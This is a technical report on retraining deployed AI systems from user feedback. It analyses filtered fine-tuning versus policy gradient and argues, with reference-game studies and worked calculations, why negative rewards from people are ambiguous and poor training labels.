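# Training deployed AI systems on successful interactions only, and why a negative reward from a person is ambiguous

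## Background: how a deployed system learns from its users

After releasing an AI system, developers can retrain it on its exchanges with people, using approval and complaints as the training signal. Some keep only the exchanges that went well, while others train on the failures too.

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a person and a model look at the same ten abstract pictures, and the person describes the ones the model should select. In one example, the person types "Select the letter S with the large triangle back side", and the model selects picture J. The person tells it to unselect that one and try again. The model switches to A, which the person calls almost right, and then to G, which the person accepts. The person next asks for a rabbit facing right. The model selects F, which the person rejects because it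 is a bird. The model replaces F with H, another bird, and when the person rejects that too, it goes back to F. Players in this experiment also wrote simply "the other one", without saying which picture they meant.

The task is a variant of the reference game. In the basic form, a speaker describes one picture in a set, the target, and the game succeeds if a listener picks it. Psychologists have used such games since the 1960s. In *COGEN*, Gul and Artzi (2024) trained a model to play both roles. They chose the game because it involves both producing and understanding language, crowdworkers learn it easily, and success is simple to measure. Their pictures, like those of Chen and colleagues, are tangrams, silhouettes that invite different descriptions. One player may see a bat where another sees a lowercase w. In the repeated form, which *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient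 Communication* (2025) sets out formally, a pair goes through the same pictures several times and both players can draw on the earlier trials.

### From a reaction to a reward

A policy is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response in a given situation. In the example, the situation, or context *x*, consists of the ten pictures, the current selection and the conversation so far. The response *a* is an action such as "deselect J, select A". P(*a* | *x*; θ) is the probability of that response in that context, where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. A reward *r* is a number attached to one response, such as +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval.

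Some of these judgements are explicit feedback, which people give on purpose. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022), people wrote instructions for a software agent in a three-dimensional game world and pressed buttons for good or bad while they watched it move. Implicit feedback has to be inferred from what the user says or does next. Chen and colleagues inferred it from words, without asking their players for a verdict. Their feedback decoder is a model that reads the player's next message and labels the preceding action positive, neutral or negative. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* (2021) uses actions instead. The system writes instructions, a person carries them out, and the reward depends on how closely the person's behaviour matches what the instructions were meant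 to convey.

The one-turn reference game shows whether the pick was correct, so Gul and Artzi could map success to +1 and failure to −1 without interpreting anyone's remarks. Over several turns, or in open conversation, the user's reaction may not match the outcome. For example, a player may accept a wrong selection because it is another of the targets.

Training then proceeds in rounds, each a cycle of deploying a model, collecting its interactions and retraining it on them. Developers deploy the current policy for a set number of interactions and store each response with its context and the reaction that followed. Many also store the probability that the policy gave the response, which they need if they later want to correct for changes in the policy. They then convert the reactions to rewards, retrain, and deploy the new policy. Suhr and Artzi pool the data from all rounds so far. Gul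 and Artzi do the same, and restart training from the original weights each round. The first policy needs other data, typically a modest number of games between two people. Gul and Artzi used 104 successful games.

Each policy produces the responses its successor trains on, so the training data contains rewards only for responses the policy gave. If the model never selects the rabbit, the log contains no reward for selecting it, even when the rabbit is correct.

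A deployed system can also use feedback without retraining. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) leave the model's weights frozen and have the model write lessons into an external memory, which is a product of the company where they work. A related difficulty arises when the system learns only that a task failed. They then restrict the lesson to what to avoid, because the feedback gives the model no correct action that it could verify. The rest of this report covers training that changes the weights.

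### Rewards, demonstrations and comparisons

Learning from users is attractive partly because it costs less. Conventional training data requires paying people to write or rank answers, whereas the users of a deployed system react to it anyway. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that annotated collections grow with the labelling budget, while interaction data grows as people use the system. They add that annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting, so their rankings reflect their own opinions more than users' aims. Chen and colleagues spent $11,180 on crowdworkers for a controlled experiment, but a company with real users would not have to recruit participants.

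Suhr and Artzi give another reason, which is that feedback concerns the model's current behavior. If the current policy mistakes birds for rabbits, users complain about that mistake until the model stops making it. Expert examples are not tied to the model's current weaknesses, and many may cover things it already does well.

But interactions with users provide less information than demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration pairs a context with a right answer, such as a description with the correct picture, G. A comparison records which of two responses to the same context a judge prefers, say G over J. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on comparisons by paid annotators. A deployed system normally gives one response at a time, so its log contains a context, one response and a reward, without the right answer or a second response to compare.

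How much information this loses depends on the sign of the reward. Suppose exactly one of the ten pictures is correct. A deserved +1 on G then identifies the right picture as fully as a demonstration would, and Suhr and Artzi train on demonstrations as examples with a reward of +1. A deserved −1 on J rules out J and leaves nine candidates. A correction such as "no, the one with the long ears" would identify the right picture, but a method that stores only the −1 discards that description.

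### Two ways to train on rewards

Filtered fine-tuning is the usual form of positive-only training, meaning training that keeps the interactions with positive feedback and discards the others. The developer collects the approved responses and runs ordinary supervised training on them, as if an expert had written them. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

Σ log P(*a* | *x*; θ), summed over the approved responses only.

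Each approved response therefore contributes the update ∇ log P(*a* | *x*; θ). The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which changing θ increases this log probability fastest, so a small step in that direction makes the approved response more probable in that context.

The policy gradient starts from a different aim, to maximise the average reward of the responses that the policy gives. For a single context this average is the sum of *r* · P(*a* | *x*; θ) over all possible responses. Its gradient contains ∇P, which equals P · ∇ log P by the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The gradient of the average reward is therefore itself an average, over responses drawn from the policy, of

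*r* · ∇ log P(*a* | *x*; θ).

REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm in this family, takes a response from the policy, along with its reward, and uses this expression as the update. A positive reward raises the log-probability of the response, a negative one lowers it, and the size of the reward scales the step.

In the exchange about the letter S and the rabbit, the person judged five actions and approved one. (The last action, the return to F, has no reward because no reaction follows it.) Filtered fine-tuning keeps the switch from A to G and makes it more probable. With rewards of +1 and −1, the policy gradient includes the same term for G and adds four more, which lower the probabilities of selecting J, switching from J to A, selecting F and switching from F to H, each in its own context. If the four rejected actions instead receive a reward of 0, their terms vanish and the policy gradient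 makes the same update as filtered fine-tuning. The step lengths differ if one method averages over five examples and the other over one, but changing the learning rate compensates for that.

Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe supervised fine-tuning as what remains of the reward-weighted objective when the negative examples are removed. The same structure appears in newer algorithms such as GRPO, a policy-gradient method commonly used to train language models on problems with checkable answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that, with two-valued rewards and some standard simplifications, GRPO amounts to weighted supervised training on both correct and incorrect responses.

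Filtered fine-tuning and the policy gradient treat successes the same way but assign different numbers to failures, so the choice between them is not a choice between imitation and reinforcement learning. Gul and Artzi assign −1 to a failure, filtered fine-tuning in effect assigns 0, and Chen and colleagues use an intermediate value, −0.1, in the variants that they train by policy gradient.

If the policy could produce unlimited fresh responses, each rewarded +1 or −1, adding the same constant to every reward would leave the average update unchanged. This is because the terms ∇ log P average to zero over the policy's own responses (the probabilities always sum to one, so no change in θ can raise them all). Adding 1 turns the rewards +1 and −1 into 2 and 0. Discarding the failures amounts to using rewards of 1 and 0, which would halve the average step but keep its direction. Le Roux and colleagues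 call this property well known and show that it fails when the training data comes from a policy other than the one being trained. Deployment data is of that kind almost by definition. It is scarce, an earlier version of the model produced it, and developers train on it many times while the policy moves away from its starting point. Under those conditions, the effect of including failures has to be determined by experiment.

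Training on successes has firmer theoretical support than training on failures. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, argue that fine-tuning on filtered data maximises a lower bound on the average reward when rewards are sparse. To see why, let *u* be the inverse propensity weight, the probability of a stored response under the new model divided by its probability under the old model that produced it. The new model's average reward equals the average of *r* · *u* over the old model's responses, where *r* is the reward. Since *u* is never smaller than 1 + log *u*, replacing *u* with 1 + log *u* cannot raise this average as long as no reward is negative. The part of the result that depends on the new model's parameters θ is the average of *r* · log P(*a* | *x*; θ), which for rewards of 1 and 0 is the objective of filtered fine-tuning.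 Raising that objective therefore raises a lower bound on the true average reward. With a negative reward, the inequality reverses and the bound no longer holds, and the log-probability term can grow without limit unless the developer reweights it.

The case for discarding failures remains unsettled. Successes may be few on hard problems, as Le Roux and colleagues observe, and training only on them tends to keep the model close to the policy that produced them. Successes are also hard to find in conversation logs. Jin and colleagues had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 percent repeated a request with some feedback or clarification added, and 1 percent were praise, so a developer who kept only open approval would keep very little of the log.

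The case for discarding failed interactions starts with the ambiguity of a −1 from a person. Gul and Artzi mention several possible reasons why a human listener may pick the wrong picture from the model's description: the description was wrong, it was ambiguous, or the listener made a mistake. In each case, the training update makes the description less probable. Whether such updates help or harm on balance depends on the task and the source of the feedback, and results from published deployments differ. The rest of this report examines when a developer should discard the failures.

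## What a negative reward from a person can mean

When a player in a reference game rejects the model's pick, the model may have made a mistake. Players also reject picks by accident, because their own description was unclear, because they had come to expect better, or because they are still reacting to something the model did two turns earlier. The log contains the same −1 in every case. In the examples below, the person describes and the model picks, as in the game with the rabbit. The same causes apply, with the roles exchanged, when the model describes and the person picks.

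### Why people reject a response

The simplest cause is that the model misread a clear description. The player asks for a rabbit facing right, only one picture resembles a rabbit, and the model selects a bird. Lowering the probability of the bird is then the right update. Such errors are common. Tang, Mao and Suhr (2024), in *Grounding Language in Multi-Perspective Referential Communication*, placed three balls in photorealistic indoor scenes. The speaker saw one of them in blue and described its location to a listener, who stood elsewhere in the room and saw all three in red. When people wrote the descriptions, human listeners found the right ball 87.6 percent of the time, and the best of five automated listeners 69.2 percent. Both groups read the same descriptions, so the gap of about 18 points comes from the model. In the 12 percent of cases where people also failed, the description or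 the person reading it must have been partly at fault.

Sometimes the description fits several pictures. If two tangrams look like birds and the player asks for "the bird", the model can pick one and still receive a −1 because the player meant the other. *Abstract Visual Reasoning with Tangram Shapes* (2022) cites this as a reason why a perfect score may be impossible in its games. Annotators had described each picture without knowing which others would appear beside it.

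Players who could check the alternatives may still give too little detail, and some cannot see the alternatives at all. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studies a puzzle in which a person (the Helper) sees a target pattern and tells an AI model (the Worker) which of 24 pieces to place. The Helper may ask for the pink spiral piece when the Worker has two. The researchers rewrote the Helpers' instructions at several levels of detail, and the error rate rose from 0 percent with the most detailed wording to 77 percent with the vaguest. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19 to 50 percent. The models could ask which piece the Helper meant, but GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on only 3.5 percent of turns, GPT-5.5 on 6.2 percent and GPT-5 on 16.7 percent. Many unclear requests therefore lead to a guess and, if the guess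 is wrong, possibly to a complaint.

To score these placements, Poelitz and colleagues annotated by hand which piece each Helper had meant. They could not use the Worker's choice as the answer, because the Worker may have picked the wrong piece. A deployed system has no such annotation, so its developers cannot easily tell a misread instruction from an ambiguous one.

People also make mistakes. A player can mean the bird and type "rabbit", forget which pictures were targets, or press the wrong button. Games between two people suggest how often people misidentify pictures when no model is involved. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) reports that listeners choosing among twelve tangrams were right about 80 percent of the time when they could talk to the speaker and 77 percent when they could not. Guessing would give 8 percent.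 *Listener Model for the PhotoBook Referential Game* (2023) reports 95.3 percent accuracy for people playing PhotoBook, a game with photographs. People make more errors when the alternatives are similar. In *Colors in Context* (2017), people choosing the colour a partner had described were right 97 percent of the time when the choices were far apart and 83 percent when they were close.

Such mistakes can recur. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) reports that people who had picked the wrong tangram were right only about half the time when they later met the same target again, possibly because they had learned that their pick was wrong but not which picture was right. A model that receives a −1 also learns only that its answer was wrong.

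People sometimes give the wrong feedback by mistake. The best evidence here comes from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), in which participants trained a virtual dog by rewarding or punishing its moves. When they responded to a move, they gave the wrong signal an estimated 8.5 percent of the time in one pair of studies and 3.4 percent in another. One participant described getting mixed up and "hitting the wrong buttons".

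A negative reaction can also concern an earlier action. Suppose the model picks a wrong picture, but the player overlooks it and describes the next target, which the model gets right. If the player then notices the old error and types "deselect the other one", a feedback decoder may attach the complaint to the correct pick just before it. Players in Chen and colleagues' study wrote messages such as "deselect the last one" and "try again", which make sense only if you know what the model did before. Chen and colleagues also treat everything the model does in one turn as a single action. When the model replaced F, a bird, with H, another bird, the player's rejection applied to both changes, although dropping F was right.

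Reaction time adds to this problem when a system acts continuously. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) put the delay between an event and a person's feedback at about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it made 6 to 24 more decisions before the feedback arrived. They corrected for the delay by assigning each signal to the action taken six steps earlier.

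The remaining cause is that people judge a response against what they expect from the model. A player may welcome a rabbit that faces the wrong way if the model has picked birds all game, but would be disappointed by the same pick from a model that normally finds the right rabbit.

### Feedback depends on earlier behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues used a virtual dog to test the role of expectations. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green squares. After every step, the workers set a slider between −50 and +50. Negative values stood for punishments such as scolding, positive values for praise and treats, and zero for doing nothing.

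The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance, so the feedback did not affect it. In the third and last episode, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. Only the first two episodes differed between participants. Some watched a "bad" dog that walked straight through the green, some an "alright" dog that took the long route from the start, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest safe route. The researchers also told participants beforehand which kind of dog they had.

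On the first step of the last episode, the average feedback was +9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after alright behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. The first average differed significantly from each of the other two. So one group mildly approved of the same step that the other two disapproved of. Individual responses varied widely, with a standard deviation above 20 in every group, so a single person's reaction would be a weak guide to any of these averages.

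MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage of an action, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*).

Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward if the policy takes action *a* in situation *s* and then continues as usual. V(*s*) is the expected total reward if it acts as usual from situation *s* onward. Suppose picking the bird is worth 0, a rabbit facing left 0.5 and the rabbit facing right 1. For a model that almost always picks the bird, V is close to 0, so the left-facing rabbit has an advantage, Q − V, of about +0.5. For a model that almost always finds the right-facing rabbit, V is close to 1, so the left-facing rabbit has an advantage of about −0.5, even though the person's preferences are the same.

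The dog study fits this formula only in part. If people reported pure advantages, a dog that had always taken the long route would have received roughly 0 for taking it again. It received −18.3 on average, the lowest of the three averages. Participants knew they were supposed to teach the fastest safe route, and they seem to have penalized the dog for not taking it, regardless of what it had done before. The study therefore supports a mixture, in which people apply the task's standard but relax it for a learner that has just improved.

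Judging by improvement does no harm if the learner uses the feedback at once, because V(*s*) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. MacGlashan and colleagues use this to show that their algorithm, COACH, converges to a local optimum when trainers give advantages as feedback. But a log that pools many rounds can contain conflicting rewards for the same response. The left-facing rabbit may have a +1 from the first round and a −1 from the fifth, because users' expectations rose in between. Positive-only training keeps the early approval and discards the later complaint, so the model continues to imitate a response that its users no longer accept.

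In the same work, an example with a method called TAMER shows that reading feedback on a fixed scale can be misleading. One of the researchers had used many rapid rewards to teach a robot to stay still whenever a pink ball was in view and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. That reward was smaller than the earlier rewards combined, so TAMER lowered its estimate of the value of staying, and the robot moved forward. A trainer who praises a behavior less because the robot has learned it can therefore cause the robot to stop doing it.

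### When people give no feedback

If people's feedback tracks the advantage, meaning how much better or worse a response is than the model's average, they give less feedback as the model settles on the right response. Once the model always gives that response, its advantage is zero. A user who says nothing may therefore be satisfied, but silence may also be how that person normally objects.

Loftin and colleagues studied this in the experiments with the virtual dog. Rats approached a field from twelve positions, one every two seconds, and the dog ran towards one of the four edges. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers called a training session balanced if the participant responded to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. In a reward-focused session, the participant responded to most correct moves but ignored most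 wrong ones, and a punishment-focused session was the reverse.

In the first two studies, 105 people completed 227 sessions, of which 125 were reward-focused, 93 balanced, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, meaning that the participant seldom responded to anything. Loftin and colleagues had recruited some of these participants from dog-training communities, where rewarding good behaviour and ignoring bad behaviour is a familiar method. When Mechanical Turk workers trained the same dog, 151 of 178 sessions were balanced and 25 reward-focused. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, so the mix of strategies seems to depend more on who the users are than on what the system looks like.

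A simple model shows how much this matters. Let ε be the probability that a trainer misjudges a move, μ₊ the probability of silence after a move that the trainer considers correct, and μ₋ the probability of silence after one that the trainer considers wrong. A correct move then meets with silence with probability

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋,

and a wrong move with probability

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋.

With ε at 8.5 percent, as in the first two studies, a reward-focused trainer with μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9 stays silent after 17 percent of correct moves and 83 percent of wrong ones. Silence is therefore about five times as likely after an error. For a punishment-focused trainer, with the two μ values swapped, silence is about five times as likely after a correct move. For a balanced trainer, whose two values are equal, silence gives no information about whether the move was correct.

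An algorithm can learn from a trainer's silence if it can identify the trainer's feedback strategy. Loftin and colleagues built one that infers the strategy from feedback on moves already known to be right or wrong. In their second study, it learned the complete task in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version that assumed balanced feedback and so ignored silence. Most participants in that study were reward-focused, which favours a method that can use silence.

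Numerical rewards hide these differences. Developers usually record silence as 0, and Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that a learner cannot tell whether to keep or change a response that scored 0, because 0 is better than −1 but worse than +1. Trainers also change strategy during a session. In the first study, 10 of the 64 sessions that began reward-focused ended balanced, often after the dog had improved. Those trainers began to punish errors they would earlier have ignored. If users of a deployed system behave similarly, complaints per error can rise even as the system improves.

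The same signal can also mean different things depending on who gives it. AIhub's *Learning personalized reward functions with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2023) gives the example of tail-wagging, which can show excitement in a dog and outrage in a cat. In its real case, Facebook readers express their preferences with different emoji reactions depending on the news page they read. A fixed formula for turning these reactions into rewards gave some groups much better recommendations than others.

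### How reliable feedback is as the model improves

The number of undeserved negative rewards depends on how people give rewards and on how often the model is right. A response is correct if the model picked the picture the person intended. Suppose people give negative rewards to 10 percent of correct responses and 95 percent of wrong ones, and positive rewards to the rest.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 60 percent are correct. People give negative rewards to 60 of the 600 correct responses and 380 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 14 percent of the 440 negative rewards are undeserved. The other 560 responses receive positive rewards, and 20 of them, about 4 percent, are wrong.

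Now suppose the model is right 90 percent of the time and people's habits stay the same. The 900 correct responses draw 90 negatives and the 100 wrong ones draw 95, so about 49 percent of the negatives are undeserved. Only 5 of the 815 positives, or 0.6 percent, fall on wrong responses. Users are as careful as before, but the model makes fewer errors, so it gets fewer deserved negatives, and its additional correct responses draw more undeserved ones.

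In general, let *p* be the model's accuracy, *f* the share of correct responses that draw a negative, and *m* the share of wrong responses that draw a positive. By Bayes' rule,

share of negatives on correct responses = *pf* / [*pf* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)],

share of positives on wrong responses = (1 − *p*)*m* / [(1 − *p*)*m* + *p*(1 − *f*)].

As *p* rises, the first share grows and the second shrinks. Some methods for learning from people use a single error rate for both kinds of feedback. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes one such method, *Advise*, which assumes that feedback is correct with one fixed probability. Two rates are more realistic, because people may reject a right answer and approve a wrong one for different reasons.

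The example assumes that people praise only 5 percent of wrong responses, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. People may praise wrong responses more often, out of politeness or because they have not noticed the error. Poelitz and colleagues measured such rates by showing participants recordings of the puzzle game and asking how they would respond to each placement if they were the Helper. People who could see the Worker's board accepted 64.8 percent of correct placements and 30.1 percent of wrong ones. People who could not see it accepted 79.0 percent of correct placements and 78.3 percent of wrong ones.

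The table applies these rates to models that are right 60 or 90 percent of the time. It counts every refusal to accept as a negative, although some participants only wanted to ask a question or give a more specific instruction. It also includes a variant of the original example in which people praise 30 percent of wrong responses.

| Assumed feedback | Negatives on correct responses, model 60% right | Negatives on correct responses, model 90% right | Positives on wrong responses, model 60% right | Positives on wrong responses, model 90% right |
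|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 10%, *m* = 5% | 14% | 49% | 4% | 0.6% |
| *f* = 10%, *m* = 30% | 18% | 56% | 18% | 4% |
| Board visible (*f* = 35%, *m* = 30%) | 43% | 82% | 24% | 5% |
| Board hidden (*f* = 21%, *m* = 78%) | 59% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

The trend holds in every row, but positives are not always more reliable than negatives. In the second row, the two are about equally misleading at 60 percent accuracy. With the board hidden, feedback is almost worthless, because when the model is right 60 percent of the time, 40 percent of the positives fall on wrong responses, just as they would if people approved at random.

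For weak models the order can reverse. The Worker was right on only about 36 percent of the turns in this study. At that accuracy, with the board visible, about 45 percent of positives would fall on wrong placements and only 22 percent of negatives on correct ones. Comparing the two formulas shows where the order changes. Negatives are the less reliable signal when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > √[*m*(1 − *m*) / *f*(1 − *f*)].

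With the rates in the original example, this happens when accuracy is above 42 percent. If *m* is 30 percent, it happens above 60 percent. Because *m*(1 − *m*) is never more than one quarter, when *f* is 10 percent the threshold is at most 62.5 percent, no matter how freely people praise.

These figures count a negative as misleading only when the model picked the picture the person intended. If the description fitted two birds, or the person typed "rabbit" and meant the bird, the calculation treats the negative for a wrong pick as deserved. But the model's reading of the words was reasonable, and the update makes that reading less probable. The share of misleading negatives is therefore higher than the table shows.

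The calculation also assumes that people's habits stay fixed while the model improves, and the dog study gives reason to doubt this. People in that study approved of an imperfect step from a dog that had been doing badly but disapproved of the same step from the other dogs. If users treat models the same way, *m* is high at first and falls later. Suppose it falls from 30 to 5 percent as accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, with *f* still at 10 percent. The share of positives that go to wrong responses then drops from 18 percent to 0.6 percent. Early approvals would be much less trustworthy than late ones, and a developer who pools all rounds would train on both as if they were equally good.

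## Why a failure makes a poor training label

A negative reward is a poor training label even when it is deserved. Suppose the model selects a bird when the person clearly asked for a rabbit, and receives a −1. That reward contains little information about what the model should have done, and the most obvious way of training on it can ruin the model.

### What a success and a failure reveal

The information that a success or failure carries about the target can be measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the target is one of ten equally likely pictures, a success carries log₂(10) = 3.32 bits. A failure leaves nine candidates, so it carries only log₂(10/9) = 0.15 bits. With two pictures, a failure identifies the target by elimination, so both outcomes carry one bit.

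The gap between the information in a success and in a failure widens quickly as the number of possible responses grows. In the game that Chen and colleagues designed, three to five of the ten pictures are targets, so there are 582 possible target sets. A model that guessed the whole set at once would gain 9.18 bits from a success and 0.0025 bits from a failure.

Failures in the same context can together identify the right answer. With ten pictures to choose from, nine different wrong picks identify the target as surely as one success. But a deployment log seldom contains the same pictures with the same description nine times.

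The figures change if the model already favours some pictures over others. Suppose it gives its first guess a probability of 0.60, its second guess 0.30 and each of the other eight pictures 0.0125, and that these probabilities are realistic. A success on the first guess then carries log₂(1/0.60) = 0.74 bits, and a failure carries log₂(1/0.40) = 1.32 bits. The failure is more informative because it is more surprising, but it reduces the remaining uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the probabilities, only from 1.60 to 1.56 bits, whereas a success reduces it to zero.

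If the model instead tries one of the eight unlikely pictures and fails, it gains only 0.018 bits, because it had already assigned that picture a low probability of being right. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a similar finding by Hamdan and Yuret from experiments on language models, where near misses gave a substantially stronger training signal than random wrong answers.

### One label for a whole sentence

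A model that writes text has a practically unlimited number of possible responses. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word strings, and a −1 rules out just one of them. A +1 supplies one right answer, which is enough for supervised training even though many other instructions may be right for the same situation.

A single reward also applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a sentence. In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi give the example of an instruction to grab the black heart "to your left" when the heart was in front of the player. Only the direction was wrong, but a reward of −1 on the sentence also makes the correct words less probable, because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

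A +1 also applies to the whole sentence, so it can reinforce a clumsy phrase that happened to do no harm. Imitating all of an approved sentence is still reasonable, unlike avoiding all of a rejected one, because the approved sentence worked as a whole. The errors can average out over a large log, because "black heart" also occurs in approved instructions, and training on those raises its probability again. This requires plenty of data and enough successes to offset the failures.

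### What one update does to the other options

A penalty takes probability away from one response, and the other responses must receive it. To see which ones do, take the ten pictures with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and eight times 0.0125. The model computes a score for each picture, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. With a step size of 1, a policy-gradient update for a response *a* with reward *r* changes the logit of *a* by

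*r* · (1 − P(*a*))

and the logit of every other option *b* by

−*r* · P(*b*).

The table shows the result of several such updates. The entropy in the last column would be 3.32 bits if all ten pictures were equally probable and 0 if the model were certain.

| Update | First guess | Second guess | Each other picture | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.0125 | 1.60 |
| +1 for the first guess | 0.736 | 0.183 | 0.0102 | 1.31 |
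| −1 for the first guess | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.0139 | 1.73 |
| −1 for the first guess, five times | 0.002 | 0.984 | 0.0018 | 0.17 |
| −1 for one of the eight other pictures | 0.687 | 0.254 | 0.0080 (penalised picture: 0.0029) | 1.29 |

After one penalty, the second guess becomes the most probable answer, whether or not it is right. Nothing in the feedback supports it over the remaining eight pictures. If the update ruled out the first guess and kept the other options in proportion, the second guess would stay 24 times as probable as each of the others. Instead, one update raises that ratio to 32, and five updates raise it to about 560. This happens because the term P(*b*) gives the largest increase in logit to the most probable of the remaining options.

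In the table, penalties sometimes raise the entropy and sometimes lower it. Chen and colleagues write that, without information about what a good action is, negative rewards "simply encourage a uniform distribution". Kojima and colleagues suggest more cautiously that penalties may have kept their model's choice of words more varied. Chen and colleagues' claim holds for a model that gives all options about equal probability, because the probability removed by a penalty then spreads evenly over the other options. It also holds for the first penalty in the table, which raises the entropy slightly. But repeated penalties on the same response lower the entropy, and so does a single penalty on an unlikely response. In the last row of the table, only the most probable picture gains probability, and the entropy ends up lower than after a success.

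*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that penalising a response always raises the probability of the most probable other response, and that this "squeezing effect" is stronger if the penalised response was already improbable. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), the same effect destabilises direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The instability comes from rejected responses that are already improbable, because their contribution to the gradient remains too large.

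The effect of a full training run can differ from what the calculation for a single step suggests. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained a language model on mathematics problems using only its wrong answers. The entropy of its output stayed close to that of the original model, while training only on right answers reduced it quickly. They sampled new answers from the model throughout training, so they mostly penalised answers that were still likely under the model. They also analyse a loss based on a response's probability instead of its log probability, and the effect of this loss fades once a response becomes rare.

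In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked at points throughout training whether penalties had pushed the model towards or away from the answers it gave once training finished. When they trained on failures alone, the penalties steadily pushed the model towards those final answers. In two common policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, the penalties mainly offset the effect of the rewards. This fits a weaker version of the claim about uniformity, in which penalties slow the concentration that successes cause. For a developer who reuses old logs, the squeezing effect is the greater concern, because old failures become unlikely responses as the model changes.

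### A loss without a lower limit

The simplest way to train on a failure is to treat it as a classification example with the target "not this". Supervised training on a success minimises −log P(*a* | *x*; θ), and for a failure the developer reverses the sign and minimises log P. The loss on a success is never below 0, which it reaches when P is 1, but the loss on a failure goes to minus infinity as P goes to 0.

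Raising the probability of a successful response from 0.5 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.69, after which that response cannot lower it further. Reducing the probability of a failed response from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss by 13.8, about twenty times as much, although users would not notice the difference. A few failures can therefore dominate the total loss. The updates are similarly unbalanced, because the change to a response's own logit has size 1 − P, which shrinks to zero as the model learns a success but approaches its maximum as the model unlearns a failure.

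Le Roux and colleagues point out that this does not happen if every training response comes fresh from the current model, because a response with a tiny probability then hardly ever appears in the data. A stored failure, however, returns in every pass. Kojima and colleagues made 400 passes through their data in each round and found that training on failures without a correction gave a largely unusable system. When Le Roux and colleagues applied plain REINFORCE to old data, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell substantially.

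A developer can also train a model to avoid a response without an unlimited loss, by maximising log(1 − P), the log-probability of giving any other response, which cannot exceed 0. Unlikelihood training is based on this idea. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, count it among the first methods for training language models on a good-or-bad signal, but they cite a comparison in which it did worse than training on both good and bad responses with a label in front of each.

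### Weighting failures by their current probability

Kojima and colleagues kept the log-probability and multiplied each failure by its inverse propensity weight, *u* = P(*a* | *x*; θ) / P_old, where P_old is the response's probability under the old model. Since ∇ log P equals ∇P / P, the update for a failure with reward −1 becomes

−*u* · ∇ log P = −(P / P_old) · (∇P / P) = −∇P / P_old.

P_old is a fixed number in the log, so training lowers P itself, divided by a constant, and P cannot fall below 0. The response's own logit now changes by P(1 − P) / P_old, which shrinks as P falls. For a failure that had a probability of 0.60 when the model gave it, the change is 0.40 at first, 0.15 when P reaches 0.1, and 0.017 when P reaches 0.01. Without the weight, the changes would be 0.40, 0.90 and 0.99.

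Statisticians normally apply this weight to all examples, but Kojima and colleagues left it off the successes. Because the probability of any particular sentence is small, the weight of a success could become very large as training made that sentence more probable. Le Roux and colleagues add that a success with a low current probability would receive a weight near 0, so the model would take a long time to learn it. Both groups therefore apply ordinary supervised updates to successes.

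The weight can also grow. If twenty tokens in a sentence each become 1.2 times as probable as in the old model, the sentence's weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Le Roux and colleagues cap the weight at 1, so that a failure never counts for more than it would without the weight. Several teams whose deployments appear in later sections, including Chen and colleagues, use the weight without mentioning a cap.

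In the ten-picture example, the weight reduces the damage from repeated penalties. After five updates with the weight, the first guess has a probability of 0.093 and the second 0.829, compared with 0.002 and 0.984 without it. The second guess still gains slightly more than the first loses, because the other eight pictures also become less probable.

### KTO and other limits on the loss

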